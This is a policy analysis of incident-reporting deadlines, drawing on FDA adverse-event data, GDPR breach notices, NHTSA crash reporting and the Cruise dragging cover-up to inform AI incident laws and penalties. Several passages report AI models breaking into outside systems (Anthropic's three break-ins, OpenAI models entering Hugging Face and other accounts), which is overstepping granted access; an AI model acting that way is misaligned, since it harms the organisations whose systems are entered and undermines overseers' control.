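Drug makers in the United States missed the 15-day deadline for reporting serious and unexpected side effects about one time in ten. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, studied more than 1.6 million reports made to the FDA from January 2004 to June 2014 (dates from AJMC). They found that 160,383 reports, or 9.94%, were late, and that 40,464 of these involved a patient's death (Medical Xpress, *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA*, 2015). Nearly a quarter of the late reports came more than 180 days after the company first had the information (Worst Pills, Best Pills newsletter).

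Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Ma and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may spend longer verifying them, though the rules don't allow extra time for this. If so, some companies were choosing accuracy over speed when reporting deaths. But the dates don't show why a report was late, and Healio (2015) quotes the researchers' call for further work on the causes. The researchers also think their figure understates the problem, because the FDA has accused manufacturers in warning letters of classing serious reactions as less serious, which exempts them from the 15-day rule.

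Makers of medical devices have 30 days to report, twice as long, and they are late more often. In a March 2025 study in The BMJ, Alexander Everhart and colleagues compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results for 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

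| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates are missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Among the reports with valid dates, 16% missed the deadline. BMJ Group puts the total number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that figure is correct only if every report without a valid date was late.

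Two-thirds of the late device reports were more than 180 days old when they arrived, so they would also have missed a deadline of 60 or 90 days. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). If 30 days were too short, one would expect lateness to be more widespread. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers concluded that reporting on time is feasible and blamed weak enforcement. MedTech Dive also cites the case of Philips, which had accumulated thousands of reports about breathing machines with defective foam before it notified the FDA.

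About 7% of the device reports involving a death were late, compared with 14% of those about malfunctions. This is the opposite of the pattern in the drug study, so companies don't always take longer to report deaths. Among reports with valid dates, however, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

Each study measures compliance with a single fixed deadline, so neither isolates the effect of the deadline's length. Comparing the two doesn't isolate it either, because drug and device makers differ in too many other ways, including how hard it is to find out what went wrong. The comparison does weaken the claim that companies report late mainly because they need a few more days.

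#### What faster reports would change

*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* comes closer to testing the effect of speed itself. The researchers recalculated when the standard statistical tests would have flagged side effects that regulators eventually recognised, if every report had reached the FDA 15 days after the patient fell ill. For rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause severe muscle breakdown, the tests would have raised an alarm in the first month after the drug's release, instead of five to ten months after it, depending on the test. For aripiprazole, a drug for psychosis, two of the tests would have raised an alarm about three months earlier, and the third no earlier.

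These are large gains, but a shorter deadline for manufacturers would capture only part of them. The simulation removes the whole delay since the patient fell ill, including the weeks or months before a doctor suspects the drug and tells the company. The manufacturer's 15 days start only after that. The simulation also leaves the number and content of the reports unchanged, although critics of short deadlines expect both to get worse. It shows that removing long delays is valuable if quality doesn't suffer, but not whether legislators should choose a deadline of three days or 15.

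Most drug side effects are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. Manufacturers probably never learned of many of the missing cases, so no deadline applied to them.

### Too many reports from drug trials

Drug trials provide the best-documented case of excessive reporting. Companies running trials in the United States must send urgent reports of suspected side effects that are serious and unexpected to the FDA and the doctors taking part. For years the FDA did not say clearly how strong the suspicion had to be. According to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), companies responded by sending large numbers of individual cases, typically within 15 days, without enough context to interpret them.

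In 2010 the FDA tightened its definitions of what companies should report. A company should report a case only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, and it should pool cases that are uninformative individually. FDA officials expected fewer and better reports.

The FDA's new rule did not solve the problem of uninformative safety reports. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), by Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues at the FDA, found that the agency's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. The number per drug under study rose slightly after the rule changed. The officials also examined 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them informative.

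Mezher (2016) writes in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* that more than half of the 160 reports described side effects that the companies had already listed in the investigator's brochure, which tells trial doctors what to expect from the drug. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, such as a complication of the cancer itself.

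The 15-day limit does not seem to explain why companies report reactions already listed in the brochure. Anyone can check a reaction against the brochure in a few minutes, so these companies aren't short of time. The FDA officials name different countries' conflicting rules, fear of liability and unclear thresholds for pooled reporting as the main barriers. A company that fears being blamed for leaving out a reaction will report it as readily on day 15 as on day three.

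The time limits were also the same before and after 2010, so the comparison tests a change in what companies had to report. It suggests that a narrower definition alone doesn't reduce the number of reports if companies still feel safer sending everything. Legislators who plan to limit AI reports by raising the threshold should consider this.

#### Later changes at the FDA

The FDA issued guidance in 2012 and a draft on pooled analysis in 2015, combined the two in another draft in 2021, and published the final version in December 2025 (FDA, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, 2025). RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025) describes one of the guidance's aims as reducing "over-reporting" of events that don't reflect a real change in risk. The final version revises the recommended methods so that companies less often have to reveal which patients received the drug, because revealing this can spoil a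 trial.

Pooling cases gives up some speed for accuracy. If five elderly patients in a drug trial have heart attacks, no single case is strong evidence that the drug was responsible. The company can compare the heart attack rate with that of patients who didn't receive the drug, and report once the difference suggests that the drug is the cause. The FDA may hear about the first heart attack later, but the report will include evidence of a link to the drug.

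The agency has also made reports easier to handle. Companies used to send them as PDF files, and Eglovitch (2024) reports in *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance* that the FDA called reviewing these files "inefficient and labor intensive". Since 1 April 2026, companies have had to submit the reports to the agency's side-effect database. In the worked example, pooling would bring the number of reports below 510, and the database would raise the number the regulator can examine above 60. The FDA could do both without changing the deadline.

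### Breach notices in Europe and filings to American investors

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) reported an average of 363 personal data breach notifications a day under the GDPR in the year to January 2025, up from 335 the year before. The 2026 edition reported an average of 443 for the following year, a rise of 22%. DLA Piper estimated part of the total because some countries publish only partial figures and others publish none.

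The 72-hour deadline didn't change in those years, so its length can't explain the jump. In 2025 DLA Piper attributed the slow growth to organisations becoming wary of reporting, because a notification can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. A year later it wrote that the cause of the sharp rise was unclear but might include more cyberattacks, media attention and new reporting laws. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes the same difficulty in interpreting counts of AI incidents, which depend on how often systems fail, how much people use them and how readily people report failures.

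The number of reports is nevertheless one reason the EU wants to relax the duty. DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated" and keen to concentrate on the serious cases. Ministers also emphasise cost. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Ireland's Thomas Byrne as saying that the Council's version would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". None of these reasons depends on showing that organisations make fewer mistakes in 96 hours than in 72.

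Some of the volume comes from events that must be reported separately under several laws. The Commission proposed a single European portal to deal with this. The member states prefer a national entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The law can't change soon, because Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

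If the EU adopts the longer deadline and the higher threshold together, researchers will find it hard to separate their effects. Notifications should fall because fewer breaches qualify, but an analyst could wrongly attribute the drop to the extra day. A better test would look only at high-risk breaches, which organisations must report under both the old and new rules, and compare how often they corrected their first reports before and after the change.

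Under the American rule for listed companies, a first filing can become outdated. In January 2024, a week after detecting an intrusion, Microsoft told investors that state-backed hackers had taken emails from some employees' accounts. It had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. In March it amended the filing to add that the hackers had used what they found to access, or try to access, some of its source code and internal systems. The January filing was still useful because investors and customers learned of the attack about seven weeks before Microsoft could describe its extent.

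Other companies also used the new form for incidents that they hadn't judged material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to put such notices under a different heading, so that investors wouldn't assume every notice described a serious incident. The four-day limit can't have forced these early filings, because it starts only when a company decides that an incident is material. Caution is a more likely explanation, as it was in the drug trials.

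### What may carry over to AI

One fault in an AI model can recur in every copy, which makes delay more harmful. Suppose a chatbot handles 50 million conversations a day, and a new version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million. That version would give 50 dangerous answers a day, or 600 in the 12 days between a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one.

However, the developer can often stop all 50 a day with a single update, without a regulator's help. An early report helps most when the developer can't or won't act alone. It may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, or other companies may have the same weakness. If it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. In these cases a regulator could order a withdrawal or warn people outside the company, and 12 days would matter a great deal.

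The regulator could receive the 600 dangerous answers as 600 separate reports, or as one report about one fault with a running count. In the worked example, if each fault accounted for ten of the suspected incidents and companies grouped their reports by fault, the 510 reports under the 72-hour limit would become 51, and the regulator could examine them all. Requiring one report per fault could therefore make a short deadline manageable, though companies would need some guidance on when two failures share a cause.

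AI developers may be able to check a suspicion faster than drug makers can. An engineer can replay a logged conversation on the same version of the model many times in an afternoon, while a doctor can't safely repeat a patient's overdose. If companies could rule out 90% of false alarms, rather than half, within 72 hours, the regulator would receive 118 reports and find about ten real incidents in a random sample of 60. Agents are harder to check this way because the websites and systems they acted on may have changed since.

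Anthropic's July 2026 account of the three break-ins by its models suggests which facts are safe to report early. The company later withdrew part of its explanation of what the models had believed. The basic facts about which systems the models had entered, and how, remained accurate and were enough for the three organisations to start checking their own systems. A first report on the systems affected, the model and the dates will probably need less correction than one that must explain why the model acted as it did. This is a single case with no legal deadline, so it can't show the effect of a longer or shorter one.

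Experience with AI in medicine suggests that regulators may get too few reports rather than too many. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked only 943 reports to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, just over one per device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, about one in 24,000, concerned software-only products.

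Part of the explanation may be that there are fewer such products and that they do less harm than a faulty pump. But a nurse can see that a pump has stopped, while a program that misses a tumour on a scan looks the same as when it works. The patient may learn of the tumour a year later and never connect it with the software. Cutting the FDA's deadline from 30 days to three would achieve very little for such failures, because nobody has noticed anything to report.

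#### A test of the deadline itself

To isolate the effect of a deadline's length, researchers would need companies that report the same kind of event under different limits, as medical device manufacturers do. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists limits for reporting a death linked to a device that range from 24 hours in China to ten days in the EU and Canada and 30 days in the United States. Comparing one manufacturer's reports to each regulator about the same death would show what the manufacturer learned in the extra time, although national differences in forms and penalties would complicate the result.

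California and New York will create a similar opportunity for AI in January 2027, when they will use the same definition of an incident but set different deadlines. If a developer reports an event to New York on day three and to California on day 15, officials could count the facts that changed between the two reports, allowing for the different wording on when each deadline starts to run. The comparison would fail if developers sent California a copy of the New York report on day three. There may also be very few pairs of reports to compare, because the definition is so narrow.

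## First reports and corrections: the record of driverless cars

Staged reporting, which the AI Act and several cyber laws allow, works only if the first report doesn't mislead readers. The report can leave out what the company doesn't yet know, but it must include any known facts needed to prevent a false impression.

If a nursery phones parents to say that their daughter fell off the climbing frame and nobody saw how, the call is incomplete. If the staff say only that she "had a fall" when they know she blacked out for a minute, the statement is true, but the parents don't know that she may need to go to hospital.

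### NHTSA's Standing General Order

In June 2021, the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. There were 106 of them in May 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software.

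The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watch. A company may have to report a crash if either kind was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

The reporting period begins when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company may therefore have to report a crash before confirming that it happened. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA says it wants reports "while the evidence is still fresh" and rejects proposals for independent verification,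 partly because checking would delay the reports.

NHTSA has changed the deadlines twice. At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021) and had to send an update by the tenth day. According to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), the agency added a five-day limit in 2023 for less serious crashes.

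NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Some observers had expected the Trump administration to repeal it after taking office that year, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five calendar days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, the same limit applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

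The fixed ten-day update is no longer required either. A company now has to update a five-day report only if it receives materially new or different information, and the update is due on the 15th of the following month. Information received in October is therefore due on 15 November, which gives the company 45 days to report it if it arrives on 1 October and 15 days if it arrives on 31 October.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It rejected a trade group's request to count five business days instead of five calendar days, noting that companies can correct a first report later. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

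NHTSA's instructions on missing information are stricter than those in most AI laws. A company that doesn't have everything by the deadline must file what it has, give a reason for each answer it can't provide, and update the report later. If it discovers an error, it should contact the agency as soon as possible.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at roughly seven miles an hour.

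Cruise (2024) later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to examine its dealings with regulators. The findings show, almost hour by hour, what Cruise employees knew and what they told NHTSA.

| Time in 2023 | Inside Cruise | What Cruise told NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The crash happens. | |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director posts that the car moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. The channel has 77 employees in it. | |
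| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 employees, and then the senior leaders, discuss the dragging. | |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare for a call with NHTSA. Their notes describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". | |
| 10:30 a.m. | | On the call, the video fails before the dragging appears. Nobody from Cruise mentions it. |
| 1:40 p.m. | | Cruise sends the full 45-second video. |
| 2:37 p.m. | | Cruise files its one-day report, which omits the dragging. |
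| 10 October | | The ten-day report states that there are "no updates". |
| 3 November | | A third report mentions the dragging for the first time. |

The one-day deadline didn't cause Cruise to leave out the dragging. Cruise filed its first report 17 hours after the crash, nearly seven hours before it was due, and its engineering director had described the dragging almost 11 hours before that filing. A five-day deadline would probably have made no difference, since Cruise still left it out a week later.

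#### How the reports went wrong

A paralegal wrote the first report and said afterwards that he hadn't known about the dragging. He sent his draft to several colleagues for approval, including the deputy general counsel whose view is in the "biggest issue" note. They changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about damage to the car. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. An employee can write a misleading report in good faith if the people who know the facts don't pass them on, so a report has to be judged by what the company knew rather than what its writer knew.

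The ten-day report should have caught the mistake. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the injured woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the company's incident database and reported no updates. Cruise's procedure made this outcome more likely, because the paralegal needed a supervisor's approval only if he decided something had changed.

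Some employees defended the reports, believing that the order was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred and that the movement afterwards was not part of the crash. But the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Quinn Emanuel rejected the narrower reading, as did a Cruise employee who had set up the company's reporting system but was on holiday at the time.

Cruise's better defence is that NHTSA had the full video almost an hour before it received the written report. The agency did learn of the dragging from the video, and an official raised it with Cruise on 13 October. But NHTSA had to find the most important fact itself, in footage from nine cameras, after a call that could easily have reassured it. The participants in that call had agreed that a car should not move if someone is trapped beneath it. They were probably talking about the rescue, but Cruise's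 staff didn't explain that the car had already moved.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, said it learned of the dragging only from another agency. Cruise's employees mostly recalled showing the department the full video on 3 October, perhaps with interruptions. The department disputed this, and did not receive its own copy until ten days later. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

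Cruise's statement to journalists began as an honest mistake and became misleading when the company kept repeating it. Shortly after midnight, press staff drafted a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They didn't know that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Staff were still giving reporters that line in the afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging. According to one employee, the leaders had decided that Cruise would "lose credibility" if it edited its public statement.

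#### The law firm's findings and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials on the same day.

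The conclusion has limits, some of which the firm acknowledged. The firm interviewed none of the regulators who said that Cruise had kept facts from them. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. This omission is important because Cruise added the dragging to its third report after GM urged it to.

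In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise had reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add missing details about how its driving system had behaved. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the settlement also required quarterly meetings with the agency and a plan for better reporting, and was to last two years, with an option for a third.

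Two months later Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, so prosecutors will not pursue the charge if the company keeps to the terms for three years. *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, in Transport Topics, reports that California's utilities commission separately fined Cruise $112,500.

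The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. A company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement doesn't prove what any particular employee was thinking. But prosecutors had seen some of Cruise's privileged documents, and Cruise accepted that its first report was false. The admission deserves more weight in judging whether the report was misleading than the view of a firm that Cruise was paying.

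### Late reports from Tesla

Cruise filed on time but left out the central fact, whereas NHTSA's concern about Tesla is late reporting. On 19 August 2025 the agency opened an audit (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. For most of these crashes, the limit at the time was one or five days from notice. According to the opening document, NHTSA received many of the reports in a single batch and others one by one.

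Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. Shepardson reported in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (2025) that NHTSA would examine the cause and extent of the delays and Tesla's remedies. NHTSA wrote to Tesla about the audit on 25 September (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) and sent another letter on 10 October.

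The reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, so a report filed months after the crash can still be on time. If the fault kept the data inside the car and nobody else told Tesla about the crash, Tesla may have had no notice. Its position is much weaker if the data reached its computers but went unread, because NHTSA's definition of notice covers information received "in any form", including electronically, and doesn't require anyone to have read it. AI developers with unread logs would face the same question under a similarly worded rule.

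The Tesla case also shows a weakness of staged reporting, which depends on the company filing the first report. After that, the regulator knows when an update is due and can chase it if it's missing, but it can't request a report on a crash it hasn't heard of. NHTSA looks for such crashes in police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints, but an AI regulator would have few similar sources for failures that happen inside a company.

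### Reports the public can't read

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold, as confidential business information, the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, in which the company explains what happened. Without the narrative, a reader may learn that a person died and that the software was on, but not what the car did.

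*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons that Tesla redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from the same federal records and questioned how much the public could learn from those records.

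NHTSA receives the full text, so a redacted report isn't misleading in the way Cruise's was. A company may have a fair reason to protect a description of how its software makes decisions. The agency tells companies to mark only the words that qualify, and it can reject a claim of confidentiality. But it says it can't share confidential material with state governments. If Cruise had described the dragging fully and NHTSA had accepted that the passage was confidential, California's licensing department would still have had to learn about it some other way.

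Secrecy also removes a check on accuracy. The first public account of the dragging appeared in Forbes on 6 October 2023, after a San Francisco politician told its reporter about it, and outsiders could compare that account with what Cruise had said. Withholding a report's narrative prevents this comparison. In 2026, several organisations told NHTSA that they were worried about verifying the public reports.

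### Whether five days produced better reports than one

There appears to be no published comparison of the number or quality of reports before and after the 2025 change. Comparing the number of reports would reveal little about the effect of that change, because NHTSA changed several other rules at the same time. It stopped requiring different companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and excluded some minor crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the new rules for leaving out some crashes and doing little about underreporting.

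The older data also has errors. NHTSA says on its data page that companies sometimes classed driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, or the reverse. It now sorts crashes in its charts by a different field, and it leaves out some reports in which the type of system is unknown.

The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down 39% from 31,319 under the previous version. This estimate is the nearest thing to a comparison of the two versions, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reports are.

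NHTSA also estimates that companies will need to update 9% of five-day reports for driver assistance and 4% for driverless systems, which record more data. That would be 445 updates to 6,514 first reports a year, so five days may be long enough for most first reports to stand. But these are updates rather than errors, and a company that fails to correct a false report lowers the rate and looks more accurate, as Cruise would have when its ten-day report listed "no updates".

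A researcher could learn more by studying the kinds of crash whose reporting deadline went from one day to five. For each company, the researcher would check the first reports against police records and count the important facts that were missing or wrong. This would separate the accuracy of the first reports from the company's willingness to correct them, although redacted narratives would make the work harder for anyone outside NHTSA.

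### What a first report needs

Cruise could have sent NHTSA an accurate report on the morning after the crash, along these lines:

- Known: another car threw a pedestrian into our car's path. Our car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath.
- Not yet known: exactly why the car moved, and how much the movement added to her injuries.
- Next report: 10 October, or sooner if we find the cause.

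The second line matters because readers can't tell when a report has left something out. Someone reading Cruise's actual report would have assumed that the car stayed where it stopped. NHTSA already requires companies to explain why they can't answer a question, but a company can omit a fact from a free-form narrative without any visible gap. A direct question, such as whether the vehicle moved after the first impact, would have made it much harder to omit the dragging by accident. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether the model did anything else after the event that triggered the report, and whether it might still be doing it.

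A deadline for the follow-up report gives the regulator something to enforce. Cruise met its deadline and still didn't correct its account, so the follow-up also needs a fresh check by someone who has spoken to the investigators. Cruise's procedure required a supervisor to review changes to a report, but not a decision to leave it unchanged. A better rule would require a senior person to sign off on both. NHTSA spared companies many pointless filings by abolishing the ten-day update, but it also removed an occasion when someone had to ask whether the first report was still right.

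Staged reporting removes much of the conflict between speed and accuracy when the missing facts take time to find. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a week later it added four accounts on other services to its disclosure. If OpenAI had waited for the full list, Hugging Face would have learned of the break-in a week later.

An early report can also include facts that are likely but unconfirmed, if the company labels them that way. At 3:45 a.m., when a colleague asked whether the woman had been under the car as it moved, Cruise's engineering director answered "I believe so". A report sent at 4 a.m. could have used the same words. A statement labeled as unconfirmed can still turn out to be wrong, and an early public report that blames the wrong system may harm a company unfairly.

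But staged reporting can't make a company disclose a fact that it already has and would rather not discuss. It may make omission easier, because staff can tell themselves that the next report will deal with it. On 1 November 2023, two days before Cruise filed its third report, one of its lawyers still thought the report didn't need to mention the dragging, because a separate recall notice would cover it.

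## Penalties for late reporting and personal liability

A company that discovers an incident has reasons to keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Reporting takes staff time and may bring an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers. Legislators set penalties for late reporting so that keeping quiet will be worse for the company than reporting on time.

### When reporting is the cheaper choice

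Let *L* be what a company loses by reporting, *p* the probability that an authority discovers a concealed incident, and *F* the penalty for not having reported on time. A company that reports loses *L*. A company that keeps quiet loses nothing if it gets away with it, but if the authority finds out, it loses *L* anyway and pays *F* as well. On average, silence costs *p*(*L* + *F*), so reporting is cheaper only if *L* < *p*(*L* + *F*), which rearranges to:

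F > L(1 − p)/p

Suppose reporting an incident would cost an AI developer $10 million, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident. The penalty must exceed $40 million to make concealment more expensive on average than reporting. At exactly $40 million, a developer that conceals the incident has a 20% chance of losing $50 million, the penalty plus the $10 million cost of reporting. Its expected loss is therefore $10 million, the same as if it had reported.

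The penalty needed rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely. It is $10 million if the authority discovers half of all concealed incidents, $90 million if it discovers a tenth, and $190 million if it discovers a twentieth.

The formula leaves out some of the reasons companies have to report incidents. A cover-up damages a company's reputation more than the incident alone would, and many managers don't want to break the law, however unlikely they are to be caught. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of break-ins by their models, though California never treated OpenAI's as reportable. The formula shows how large a fine must be when these reasons are too weak to make a company report.

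### Fines for late AI reports

The table gives the maximum fines under the main AI laws. The last column shows the chance of discovery above which a company that would lose 10 million by reporting is better off reporting, assuming it would be fined the maximum if caught. The table treats dollars and euros as equal.

| Law | Maximum fine | Probability of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 91% |
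| RAISE Act (New York) and Illinois's law, first violation | $1 million | 91% |
| The same two laws, later violations | $3 million | 77% |
| RAISE Act before its 2026 amendments, first violation | $10 million | 50% |
| RAISE Act before its 2026 amendments, later violations | $30 million | 25% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 40% at €15 million; 3% for a company with a turnover of €10 billion |

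The American fines are far too small for this example. New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in New York "modest". The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that hid an incident in California might also have made a misleading statement and broken its own published safety framework, but three violations would cost it no more than $3 million.

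Both states considered larger fines. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). In New York, the March 2026 amendments reduced the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports. Even the original fines would have been less than the $40 million in the example.

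A small fine can still work if reporting costs little. With a 20% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine is enough when reporting costs less than $250,000. California keeps reports confidential, so reporting a minor incident may cost a developer little more than legal fees. But the state's law also lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A developer that reports a very damaging incident can therefore expect an investigation, so the fine gives developers the least incentive to report the incidents a regulator most needs to know about.

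#### The European fines

The European Union's fines are large enough to matter, at least for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it take urgent interim measures before it fines anyone, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Losing European customers for a few weeks could cost a large developer more than the fine.

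It is less clear which penalties apply to late reports about high-risk systems. Article 99, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of a list of duties. The list omits Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, but includes Article 16, which requires providers to have a quality management system, which must include a procedure for reporting such incidents. A provider with no procedure therefore risks the fine. A provider that has a good procedure but ignores it once could argue that the €15 million tier doesn't apply, although member states can set their own penalties for any breach of the Act.

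Article 99 also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading information, but only when a company gives it "in reply to a request". A misleading first report, which a company sends without being asked, seems to fall outside that clause.

#### After the deadline has passed

A fine can discourage reporting once a company has missed the deadline. Suppose a developer's lawyers realise on day 40 that a report was due on day 25. If the fine is the same for reporting late as for never reporting, the developer is certain to bear the fine and any other losses from disclosure if it reports, but only risks them if it stays quiet. Staying quiet therefore has a lower expected cost, however large the fine.

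The law therefore has to punish concealment much more heavily than lateness. If *L* is $10 million and *p* is 20%, the fine for concealment must exceed $40 million plus five times the fine for a late report. If the fine for a late report is $2 million, the fine for concealment must exceed $50 million.

SB 53 has no separate scale for lateness. The fine depends on "the severity of the violation", so the Attorney General could seek a smaller fine when a report is three days late, but a developer can't be sure of that in advance. The European rules give more guidance. Authorities must consider how long a breach lasted and, under Article 99, whether the company reported it itself. Illinois has a daily fine of $1,000, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that it applies to problems with a developer's registration statement and fees. Illinois's fines for incident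 reporting violations have a fixed maximum, as New York's do.

### When inspectors can't tell concealment from ignorance

The formula assumes that a company knows about its incident. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) built a model in which some companies don't know.

The model has two identical companies whose computer networks are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company first decides how much to spend on security, and spending more lowers its chance of a breach. If a breach happens, the company detects it 80% of the time, a figure based on tests of intrusion detection software. It then decides whether to report. An authority uses the reports to warn the other company, which makes the breach less likely to spread. Finally, the authority inspects some of the companies that reported nothing.

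An inspection in the model always finds a breach if there was one. But it can't show whether the company hid the breach or never noticed it, so the authority imposes the same penalty in both cases.

Companies report only if the chance of an inspection is at least *L*/(*L* + *F*), where *L* is the cost of reporting and *F* is the penalty for not reporting. Without inspections, they don't report, however high the penalty. Laube and Böhme give the example of Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the penalty equals the cost of reporting, the authority must inspect half of them, about 40,000. A higher penalty would allow fewer inspections, but it would also punish firms that didn't report an incident because they didn't know about it.

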